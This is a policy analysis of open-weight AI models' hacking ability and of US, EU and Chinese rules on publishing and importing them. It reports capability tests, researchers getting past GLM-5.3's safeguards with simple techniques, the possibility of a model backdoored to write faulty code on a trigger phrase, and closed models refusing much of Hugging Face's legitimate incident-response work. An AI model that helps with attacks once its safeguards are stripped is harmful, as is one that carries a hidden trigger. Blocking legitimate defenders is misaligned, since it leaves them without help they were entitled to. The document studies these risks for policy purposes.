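Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. In between, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly ran two main tests of the model's hacking skills (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

In each of the 41 tasks in Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, a model must build a working attack from a recent vulnerability in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model for hacking. K3 never reached the last stage, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

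In the other test, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | significantly higher |
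| Tasks where the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it a way in. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody was defending the network, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a route through it.

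The testers disabled the closed models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. This is the right way to compare the abilities of American and Chinese models, but it can mislead a regulator who wants to know how much risk K3 adds. A criminal who opens an account with an American company gets a model with its safeguards on, while K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in either test. K3 could therefore help a criminal more than the best closed models do, even if it is far less capable.

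The comparison with GLM-5.2 is more useful here because anyone could already download that model. By those figures, K3 got six steps further on the network than GLM-5.2 and scored eight percentage points higher on ExploitBench. But Commey notes that Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked accelerators (AI chips), which puts it out of reach of most small-scale criminals and defenders unless they rent the hardware.

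### GLM-5.3 and the evidence of harm

Within weeks, GLM-5.3 replaced K3 as the most worrying open model. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, introduced it in August. Z.ai first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and had published the weights by early September. It reported a score of 84.5%, higher than Fable 5's, on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities.

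Outside testers found that one Chinese model was strong but still behind the leading models. The security firm Irregular had it attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

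In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though defenders could benefit too. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in this comparison, but UK AISI had a similar experience with other open models, whose safeguards hardly hindered it.

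Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, often publishes the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and could steal files from anyone who visited a malicious web page. Security specialists have long known about this gap between a fix and its delivery. The model added to the danger by reducing the skill and money needed to exploit the gap, so part of the remedy is for software makers to deliver fixes sooner.

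It is harder to establish whether such abilities have caused much harm outside the laboratory. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in the autumn that even an open release of Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine". Lambert reasoned that GLM-5.3 was about as capable and that little seemed to have changed in the month or more since its release. A run of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" came afterwards.

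In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" understated the expense and disruption. Lambert was optimistic mainly because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. An attacker with the Firefox exploit still has to set up a malicious site and get people to visit it.

A month or two may be too short a time to find harm, because investigators may need longer to work out how an attack happened. The October attacks on South Korean financial firms did cause harm, and the attackers used both open models and a closed American one. Calculating the marginal risk would require an estimate of how much of the attacks they could have carried out without the open models, and nobody has published one.

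### How far open models trail closed ones

People often measure how far open models lag behind closed ones in months, counting from when a closed model first reached a given score to when an open model matched it. This lag matters for marginal risk because it indicates how long defenders have before an ability now behind a company's safeguards becomes available without them.

General ability covers a mix of tasks such as programming, mathematics and answering questions. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a common index on 3 December 2026. The best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Each lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights were released.

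UK AISI estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. On short tasks that test single skills, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier. On the simulated network test, which requires long planning, it only matched one from almost seven months earlier. In October Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

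| Ability | Date of estimate | Gap | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | October 2025 | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General | May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General | December 2026 | 3 months (6 for the best US open model) | Raschka |
| Cyber | January–September 2025 | 6–10 months | UK AISI |
| Cyber | July 2026 | 4–7 months | UK AISI |
| Cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |

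In the autumn figures, open models appear to be further behind in hacking than in general ability, but this may not be true of every model. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. The table also does not show that the cyber gap widened after July, because UK AISI and Epoch AI used different tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the cyber scores come from only a few tests.

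The measured gap may also understate the real one. If a test's questions are public, a developer can train on them, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found open ones four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Raschka points out that developers may also have stronger closed models they haven't released.

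Even an accurate estimate of how many months open models lag behind closed ones is a poor measure of danger unless one knows what happened in those months. The open model GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, just under the 165 of Mythos Preview, the system that caused so much alarm in April. It came this close in less than the year that the Stimson Center allowed. The best closed models had meanwhile reached 171. For a company with unrepaired software, the arrival of Mythos-like ability in a downloadable model matters more than how far that model trails the new leaders.

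### Who a restriction delays

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that it was no longer possible to reserve powerful hacking tools for well-meaning users. But a restriction that fails to stop a foreign intelligence service may still stop a teenager. Commey offers a way to include both kinds of attacker in one calculation.

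The model is theoretical and divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state hackers, can get a substitute for a withheld model by stealing it, distilling it or using a foreign one. Opportunistic adversaries mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many separate people and organisations that maintain and protect software. The calculation uses these quantities:

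- *T_S* and *T_D* are the times, in years, until sophisticated adversaries (*S*) and defenders (*D*) find an adequate substitute for the withheld model. Both are random.
- *λ_S* and *λ_D* are the rates at which they find one. The average wait is 1/*λ*, and the chance of having found a substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*λt*).
- *ρ* is the discount rate, which gives less weight to harms and benefits further in the future.
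- The remaining terms are the harm that each kind of adversary does, the harm that defenders prevent, the other benefits of access, and a cost for the fact that nobody can recall published weights.

Commey's baseline sets *λ_S* at 0.95 and *λ_D* at 0.70, which are illustrative values, not measurements. State hackers then wait about 1.05 years on average for a substitute, and defenders about 1.43. After one year, 61% of the hackers have one, compared with 50% of the defenders. Withholding the model therefore gives the hackers an advantage, and Commey proves that this happens whenever *λ_S* is greater than *λ_D*.

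That result does not settle whether to withhold the model, because a delay to defenders may be worth accepting if it also prevents a lot of harm. In a simplified version of the calculation, withholding helps overall only if sophisticated adversaries find substitutes more slowly than a threshold rate:

*λ\** = *ρθ* / (1 − *θ*)

Here *θ* is society's net gain from withholding the model if sophisticated adversaries never found a substitute, divided by the harm they would do if they had the model from the first day. Both are totals over future years, discounted at rate *ρ*.

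The following example uses Commey's illustrative rates with invented dollar amounts:

1. With the model from the first day, state hackers would do $100 million of harm.
2. Release would also cause $30 million of harm through opportunistic misuse and the impossibility of recall. It would bring $70 million in better defence and other benefits.
3. If state hackers never found a substitute, withholding would therefore leave society 100 + 30 − 70 = $60 million better off, so *θ* is 60/100, or 0.6.
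4. Commey's discount rate is 0.35. The threshold is 0.35 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.525, which corresponds to an average wait of 1.9 years.
5. The hackers' actual rate is 0.95, well above the threshold. They do 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.35) = 73% of the harm anyway, or $73 million. Withholding prevents only $27 million of harm by hackers and $30 million of other harm, and gives up $70 million of benefits. Release is better by $13 million.

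Small changes to the figures can reverse the answer. If the $30 million in the second step were $50 million, withholding would be better by $7 million. Above $70 million, withholding would be better however quickly state hackers found a substitute. The debate over access therefore still matters even if the most capable attackers already have what they need.

Commey also examines a compromise in which selected defenders get the model some time before everyone else, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos and Z.ai's did with GLM-5.3. The head start is useful only if a defender installs protection before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. If *μ* is the rate at which defenders do this and *τ* is the length of the head start, the chance of success is

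*μ* / (*μ* + *λ_S*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ_S*)*τ*))

With Commey's baseline rates, under which defenders take about five months on average (*μ* is 2.5), a six-month head start succeeds about 60% of the time and a three-week one about 13%. A longer head start doesn't help much if defenders are slow. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, and a year of exclusive access succeeds only 11% of the time. The date of public release is therefore a poor measure of such a scheme, and governments and developers would learn more by counting the systems that defenders had repaired.

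Commey ran a fuller version of the model on 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31.3%, keeping the model closed in 18.3%, and open release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the range of assumptions tested, so they are not the odds that each policy is right. When Commey allowed a wider range, keeping the model closed was best in 32.3% of combinations, almost as often as open release with safeguards.

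The model is useful because it shows what a regulator has to find out, though Commey is clear that most of this remains unmeasured. The gap of six or seven months is not an estimate of *λ_S*, because a state agency may steal a model sooner, or may need a long time after a public release to make good use of it. The rate also depends on what other countries do. If one government forbids its developers to publish while foreign developers continue, adversaries lose one of several sources. A restriction adopted by all the leading countries would lower the rate much more, so evidence that a national ban would achieve little is not evidence against an international one.

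### Defenders and the Hugging Face incident

Open-weight models also have benefits to weigh against their dangers, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face illustrates. The company investigated it with the open model GLM-5.2 after closed models refused much of the work. Its security team had to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, according to Commey, and used the model to identify the passwords and keys that the intruder had compromised. Because the team ran the model on the company's own machines, it did not have to send sensitive evidence to another company.

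The attack came from closed models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the intrusion, but nothing suggests that publishing them would have.

The incident shows that safeguards can block a legitimate defender at a bad moment, but not how often this happens. Nobody measured how much slower the investigation would have been without GLM-5.2. Closed-model companies could remove much of the problem by offering a special mode to emergency responders whose identity they had checked. Hugging Face itself recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders have their own vetted model ready for work the hosted models refuse. A hospital or power company could follow that advice with a model its developer had shared privately, so the incident supports giving defenders access more strongly than it supports publishing models for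 everyone.

Publishing a model's weights also makes them available to people who could help but whom a government couldn't list in advance. Open-source software depends on volunteers in many countries, who know their own code better than a central security team does but are unlikely to be on a list of approved partners. UK AISI adds that some safety research, including part of its own, requires the weights.

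At advertised prices, UK AISI estimated that a full run on its simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus models, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far, but about 70 runs with it would cost the same as one Opus run. The low price helps a volunteer who checks software for flaws as much as a thief who wants to try many targets.

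### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Governments have tried to contain copyable software before. For much of the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption, which scrambles messages so outsiders cannot read them, as a munition. Companies needed a licence to export it, and many sold foreigners a weakened version instead. Officials had reason to worry, since strong encryption could hide the messages of spies and criminals from American intelligence.

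In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. US export controls on encryption did not apply to books, so supporters also published the program's source code in print, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed version back into a computer. By 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

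The controls failed to keep strong encryption from anyone determined to have it. They did slow its arrival in ordinary products such as web browsers, so they delayed businesses and private users more than the spies they were aimed at. In 2015 researchers also discovered that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak encryption that the controls had allowed for export, and that attackers could trick them into using it. This is close to what Commey's model predicts when adversaries find substitutes faster than everyone else.

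The analogy between open models and encryption is weaker than advocates of open models sometimes suggest. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, whereas a model that can break into networks helps attackers directly. The spread of such a model can do far more harm, so even a partly effective restriction may be worth more than one on encryption. AI models are also harder to develop. One programmer with a home computer could write the encryption program PGP, but training a leading AI model takes a great deal of money and thousands of specialised chips. There are therefore few developers, and a government can identify those in its own country before they publish anything.

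Delaying the spread of a hacking model may also achieve more than delaying an encryption program would have. Six months may be long enough to repair many of the flaws the model would find, provided that the people who maintain the software have a comparable model to find them with. The same delay would have achieved little with an encryption program, because the program would have hidden messages just as well afterwards.

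## Rules on open-weight models and whom they affect

Governments worry about open-weight models that can hack, but they have placed few legal limits on publishing or downloading any open-weight model. Many of the measures that critics cite are drafts or recommendations, and some of the best known covered only closed models. The main ones stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Measure | Effect on open-weight models | Status |
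|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Safety duties for the largest models, open or closed | Vetoed |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | None, because it exempted published weights | Abandoned in May 2025 |
| US bill to ban trade in AI models with China (2025) | Ban on imports and exports | Not passed |
| EU AI Act | Lighter duties, except for the most powerful models | In force |
| US bans on Chinese models in government work | Ban on official use | Partly in force, wider bans proposed |
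| China's registration of AI technology exports | Developers register some models before release | In force since October 2026 |
| China's revised export catalogue | Automatic licences for most open releases | Draft |

### The American AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited exports of advanced chips and added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled technology. This entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

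A common rule of thumb for estimating that number is

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 4.5 × 10^25 operations to train, a little under half the threshold. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the calculation.

The rule divided the world into three tiers:

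1. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany.
2. Most other countries, including India, Brazil and Poland.
3. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

A Japanese company could generally have received controlled weights without applying for a licence. An Indian one would have had to apply, and a Chinese one could expect a refusal. Poland, a NATO member, ranked below Ireland, which is not in NATO. BIS could point to differences in how well countries stop goods from being resold to China, but a Polish company with good security would still have faced tighter restrictions because of its government's ranking.

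BIS exempted published weights regardless of how much computing was used to train them. It reasoned that open models were then weaker than the best closed ones and that their benefits outweighed their risks. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The control would therefore have loosened as comparable models became public, which is a useful protection against a restriction outlasting its purpose.

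Just Security links the exemption to the reaction to SB 1047, a California bill that drew intense opposition because it covered open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Gupta and Reddie make a similar complaint about compute thresholds.

Because of the exemption, a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one carefully checked company in India, but not to post them online for everyone, including the Chinese army. This made some sense while the best open models were well behind closed ones, but it makes less now that an open model has nearly matched Mythos Preview at hacking.

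BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Because an announcement cannot repeal a regulation, 4E091 remains in the text of the regulations until a formal notice takes effect. BIS said it would publish that notice in the Federal Register.

### Where the EU's lighter duties stop

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, but they must still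 meet the other two.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to release the model under a genuinely free licence. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines that ruled out licences that forbid commercial use or make users above a certain size ask for separate terms. Some of the new Chinese licences that the House Homeland Security Committee describes contain such restrictions, so models released under them may not qualify even if they can be downloaded.

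The exemption also ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The EU presumes this risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so the hypothetical model above would exceed only the European threshold. Its developer would have to test it for serious dangers, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents, even if the weights were free. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk.

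Brooks's objection that open models eventually cross such thresholds applies here. But crossing this one leads to duties rather than a ban, so a badly placed threshold does less harm. In practice, some of the duties are also harder for open developers to meet. They can test a model before release as well as anyone, but they can't easily learn about incidents on other people's computers.

These rules mostly don't apply to companies that adapt an open model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company takes on a developer's duties only if its extra training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. A hospital that adjusts a model to its own records would use far less than that, although separate rules for high-risk systems may apply if it uses the model for diagnosis.

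### American proposals against Chinese models

When DeepSeek's R1 became popular in January 2025, American politicians began to worry about imports of AI models as well as exports. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that, according to Just Security, would ban importing AI models from China and exporting models to China, including open ones. Congress has not passed it.

Governments moved faster to restrict their own use of Chinese AI. Australia, Taiwan and the state of Texas barred DeepSeek from official devices within weeks. In December 2025 Congress told the Defense Department to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. These bans leave private companies and individuals free to use the models.

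In 2026 US officials considered going further. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists a national emergency declaration that would restrict commercial transactions, a ban on government use, disclosure requirements, and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. Officials also suggested using export controls against imports, which the article calls a "puzzling idea."

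BIS's Entity List names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods or technology without a licence. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, is already on it. The listing makes it harder for Zhipu to buy American chips, but it doesn't stop Americans from downloading GLM-5.3, because downloading a model from Zhipu exports nothing to the company. Adding DeepSeek or Moonshot to the list wouldn't stop downloads of their models either. It might still deter cautious companies from using them, and officials could achieve that effect without having to defend a ban.

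Other powers are better suited to restricting imports. The Commerce Department can prohibit technology from foreign adversaries under its supply-chain rules, which it used in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian antivirus program Kaspersky. An emergency declaration would be a weaker legal basis for restricting free downloads, because the emergency law protects informational materials. A ban might also raise free-speech problems.

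The case for restriction includes several complaints about Chinese models and their developers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites CAISI tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. It adds that Chinese developers smuggle chips and distil American models, that the Chinese military uses the resulting models, and that these models are displacing American open developers.

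Only the first of these complaints is about how a model behaves, and even that one only weakly supports an import ban. A model that writes scam messages on request endangers the people who receive them, but not a delivery company that uses it to sort customer complaints. A scammer in another country can download the model regardless of American law. The complaint about the displacement of American developers concerns commercial harm.

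The Just Security article that CNAS summarises concedes that Americans can inspect an open model and run it entirely on American hardware, so that no data flows to China, but argues that this is not enough because the models are so complex. This argument has some merit for hidden behaviour. A developer could train a model to write faulty code whenever a particular phrase appears, and a buyer might never test that phrase. If tests cannot rule this out, the developer's identity is relevant evidence of the risk, especially if a government can give the developer orders. This is a much stronger reason to keep Chinese models out of power stations than out of restaurant apps.

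*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) raises concerns about the services that come with open weights. Sharma compares Chinese developers with Huawei and expects them to give models away, sell the surrounding services and profit from the dependence that follows. A buyer can avoid some of this dependence by running the weights on another company's cloud.

American technology companies have mostly defended open release. A letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August argued for a strong American open ecosystem and said that the country's AI leadership would not depend on one frontier model. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* makes a similar case but admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Both companies gain when more organisations run their own models, since Microsoft rents out computers and Nvidia sells the chips inside them.

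### Penalties for distillation

Complaints about distillation concern how a developer made its model. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The House Homeland Security Committee also describes proxy networks and false accounts, and says that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted this way. The accounts are good evidence that companies broke the rules, but weaker evidence for the committee's larger claim, because outsiders cannot easily measure how much of a model's ability came from another model's answers.

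American developers' terms of service forbid competitors from distilling their models. But suing a Chinese company for breaking those terms is difficult, and copyright gives little protection to machine-written text, so developers want the government involved. The information-sharing bill that Feith supports would help them close distillers' accounts, and the government could also put a distiller on the Entity List.

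These measures would fall on the company that did the copying. Banning everyone from using a distilled model would mostly hurt people who had no part in the copying and would do little to punish the developer, which earns nothing from a free download. The ban would also come too late to prevent it from copying the original model.

The security argument still applies when the copied ability is dangerous, but a regulator who makes this argument should be able to name the ability. The rule should also apply to a French or American company that did the same thing, because otherwise it is based on nationality.

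### The House committees' report

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party began a joint investigation in April 2026. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also consulted agencies, researchers and AI developers. The committees published five findings and five groups of recommendations in November.

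| Finding or recommendation | What it turns on |
|---|---|
| American businesses widely use Chinese open models, and much of the use is hard to track | Nationality and market share |
| Price, customisation and performance drive adoption, and America lacks a competitive alternative | Market share |
| Chinese progress rests largely on abilities extracted from American models | The developer's conduct |
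| China uses open release to make other countries dependent, with state support | Nationality and market share |
| The models are becoming more capable and may behave in ways ordinary tests miss | Model behaviour |
| Build an American alternative | Market share |
| Know which models are running | Nationality, unless it covers every model |
| Share threat information and strengthen defences | Mostly model behaviour |
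| Impose costs on illicit extraction | The developer's conduct |
| Set durable rules and work with allies | Any of these, depending on the rule |

Only one of the five findings is mainly about what the models do. The committees cite GLM-5.3's hacking ability as evidence for it, and add that someone could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. They conclude that Americans can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI still estimated a gap in October, but even a model that far behind can now be dangerous.

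This evidence concerns attackers, but most of the investigation concerns American customers. If DoorDash stopped using Chinese models, Korean banks would be no safer from a criminal with a copy of GLM-5.3. The recommendation on threat information and stronger defences addresses that danger directly and would apply equally to an attack with an American model.

According to the finding on state support, some developers run at heavy losses and rely on state funds and subsidised computing to keep going. The finding quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who combined "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is evidence of a strategy, but for ordinary business software it is closer to a trade complaint about subsidised competition than a security concern. The usual remedy in trade law is an import duty, but a free download has no price on which to charge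 one.

The most restrictive recommendation is to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The ban would be based on nationality. The risk of hidden behaviour is a good security reason for it in sensitive infrastructure. Federal contract work is a much wider category, since it can include a firm that writes training manuals or runs a cafeteria. A narrower rule could cover only models that handle sensitive data or control anything important.

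Building American open models restricts nobody. The committees are probably right that businesses would switch if the alternative were as good and as cheap, and a subsidy would achieve this without requiring anyone to label Chinese chatbots a threat. An inventory of the models in use would also be useful whatever their origin, because a company needs to know where even an American model is running if its developer finds a flaw or a government orders it switched off.

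### China's controls on its own models

Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules exempt developers that don't serve the public in China. Under a February 2024 technical standard, companies that build services on someone else's model were to use one the authorities had registered. No foreign model was known to be registered at the time, so the standard worked much like the import ban that American politicians have proposed.

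In July 2026 China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) links the talks to officials' concerns about hacking. On 16 October the Commerce and Science Ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports, and took comments until 15 November.

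The proposed bans include AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and models of any size trained on "core" national data. The ban on these models has a clear security reason, because a model can reproduce parts of its training data. AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities would be restricted, so exporting them would need a licence. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster, gives examples of the draft's numerical criteria, including more than 10^26 operations, more than 2 trillion parameters and abilities among the world's top ten.

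The compute criterion has the weaknesses that Gupta and Reddie found in the American one. The parameter criterion would cover a model the size of Kimi K3. The ranking criterion keeps up with progress automatically, but it is a stranger test because it measures a developer's competitive position, and the world's tenth-best model might be harmless or very dangerous.

For a restricted model, the treatment would depend on how it reaches foreign users. Xinhua reports the ministry's explanation:

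- Foreigners could use it through a website, an app or a programming interface without any export licence. The same goes for a lightweight version on a user's own device.
- A developer that published the technology openly would get an automatic licence or similar easy treatment, as it might if it ran the model on its own cloud abroad.
- Other installations on computers abroad would need an ordinary licence.
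- Technology already public through open release or academic papers would be outside the controls.

This is nearly the reverse of what the US government did in June, when it restricted foreigners' use of hosted models. China's approach leaves most foreign customers alone, and Chinese developers can still watch for misuse on their own servers. But the draft has the same odd effect as the AI Diffusion Rule, making it easier for a company to publish a restricted model for everyone than to install it for one foreign customer. If the danger is that criminals will get a hacking tool, publishing the model should be the harder of the two.

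Economic motives explain China's draft rule better. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that China releases models so that developers around the world will improve them, which partly offsets its shortage of advanced chips. A strict rule on publication would sacrifice those improvements. The same draft also restricts technology for making solar panels, an industry that Chinese companies lead. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan says the catalogue protects China's economic and technological interests and stops others from "cherry-picking" its technology. American officials rarely state a commercial motive so openly.

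The ministry says the revision does not target any country. It also promises easier treatment for exports needed for cooperation among members of the Shanghai-based AI organisation that China founded in July. Countries outside that group could fairly complain of the same favouritism that China saw in the American tiers.

While the draft is pending, Chinese companies must register before they export any listed technology, and state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The requirement took effect the day the ministries announced it and covers exports already under way. 玉渊谭天 reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered without trouble and then released models openly. Raschka's figures imply that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro around 4 November, nearly three weeks after registration began.

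So far, the procedure has not stopped leading releases, but it gives officials advance notice and a chance to intervene. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) says the draft shows that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026) sees a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for such models. Two weeks before the draft, Fedasiuk's *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) predicted that the strongest ones would not stay freely downloadable. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* doubts one suggested reason for a crackdown, the fear that open models will help dissidents, because China's identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to reach many people online.

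### Where a government can still intervene

Export controls depend on chokepoints, places that a transfer must pass through and where someone can stop it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that these controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

The best time to regulate an open-weight model is between training and publication, while the weights are still on the developer's own machines. China's registration requirement and the EU's testing duties apply then. American export law is poorly suited to this stage unless the Bureau of Industry and Security narrows the exclusion for published material.

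Once a model has been published, ordering a site such as Hugging Face to remove it may stop casual users, but not anyone who already has the file. A government has another chance to intervene if the model is so large that most people must rent machines to run it.

Governments can also use their powers as buyers and industry regulators to decide which models a ministry or a dam may use, without restricting anyone else's downloads. This approach suits concerns about dependence and hidden behaviour, because those dangers arise where an organisation uses the model.

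A ban on private downloads inside the United States would not affect foreign attackers but would block thousands of harmless uses along with the few sensitive ones. A government worried about hacking needs an arrangement with developers before they release their models, and for Chinese models that means an arrangement with Beijing. The US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This makes such an arrangement less unlikely than before.

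### How far security rules have spread to open models

The evidence does not yet support critics who say that security policy has closed off open models. The US government exempted open models from its broadest AI export rule and then abandoned the rule. The June 2026 order applied to hosted closed models, and it seems to have helped open ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders. Lawfare adds that a day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's open Qwen.

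The charge of over-securitisation is more convincing against some proposals. Hawley's bill would cover every Chinese model, even one that only translates menus, and a general ban on Chinese models in federal contract work would also go beyond the published evidence of danger. Informal pressure is harder to judge, because when a company quietly drops a Chinese model after a hostile hearing, there is no rule to challenge. However, the House committees found that adoption of Chinese models was increasing, so any such pressure had not yet had much effect.

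China's registration requirement is closer to a security check on publishing weights than anything in force in the United States. Companies appear to pass it easily, so it would be premature to call it over-securitisation unless officials began refusing releases without identifying a danger.

A change of policy in Beijing would affect many governments that had no say in it. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which involve large language models. Of the 40 that disclose how they build their models, 23 rely wholly or partly on existing open weights. These projects can keep the weights they have downloaded, but a project that planned to build on the next Chinese release might have to find another model. CFG warns Europe that adopting Chinese open models uncritically only replaces one dependence with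 another. The American models that could replace the Chinese ones are mostly closed, so foreigners could lose access to them, as they did in June.

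## Limits on renting computing power through the cloud

Chinese companies that cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips can rent them in other countries, one of the gaps Feith wants Congress to close. American law allowed this until November 2026, because BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that data centres abroad could therefore serve customers in countries where shipping the chips would have required a licence.

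Renting computing power is different from smuggling chips, though one company can do both. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Checking that the chips are still in the data centre would detect smuggling but not renting.

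The US government has the most control over a chip when it is sold. After that, the data centre's operator chooses the customers, and may know only which company signed the contract. That company may be a reseller or a local subsidiary of a firm in Beijing.

### Two earlier proposals

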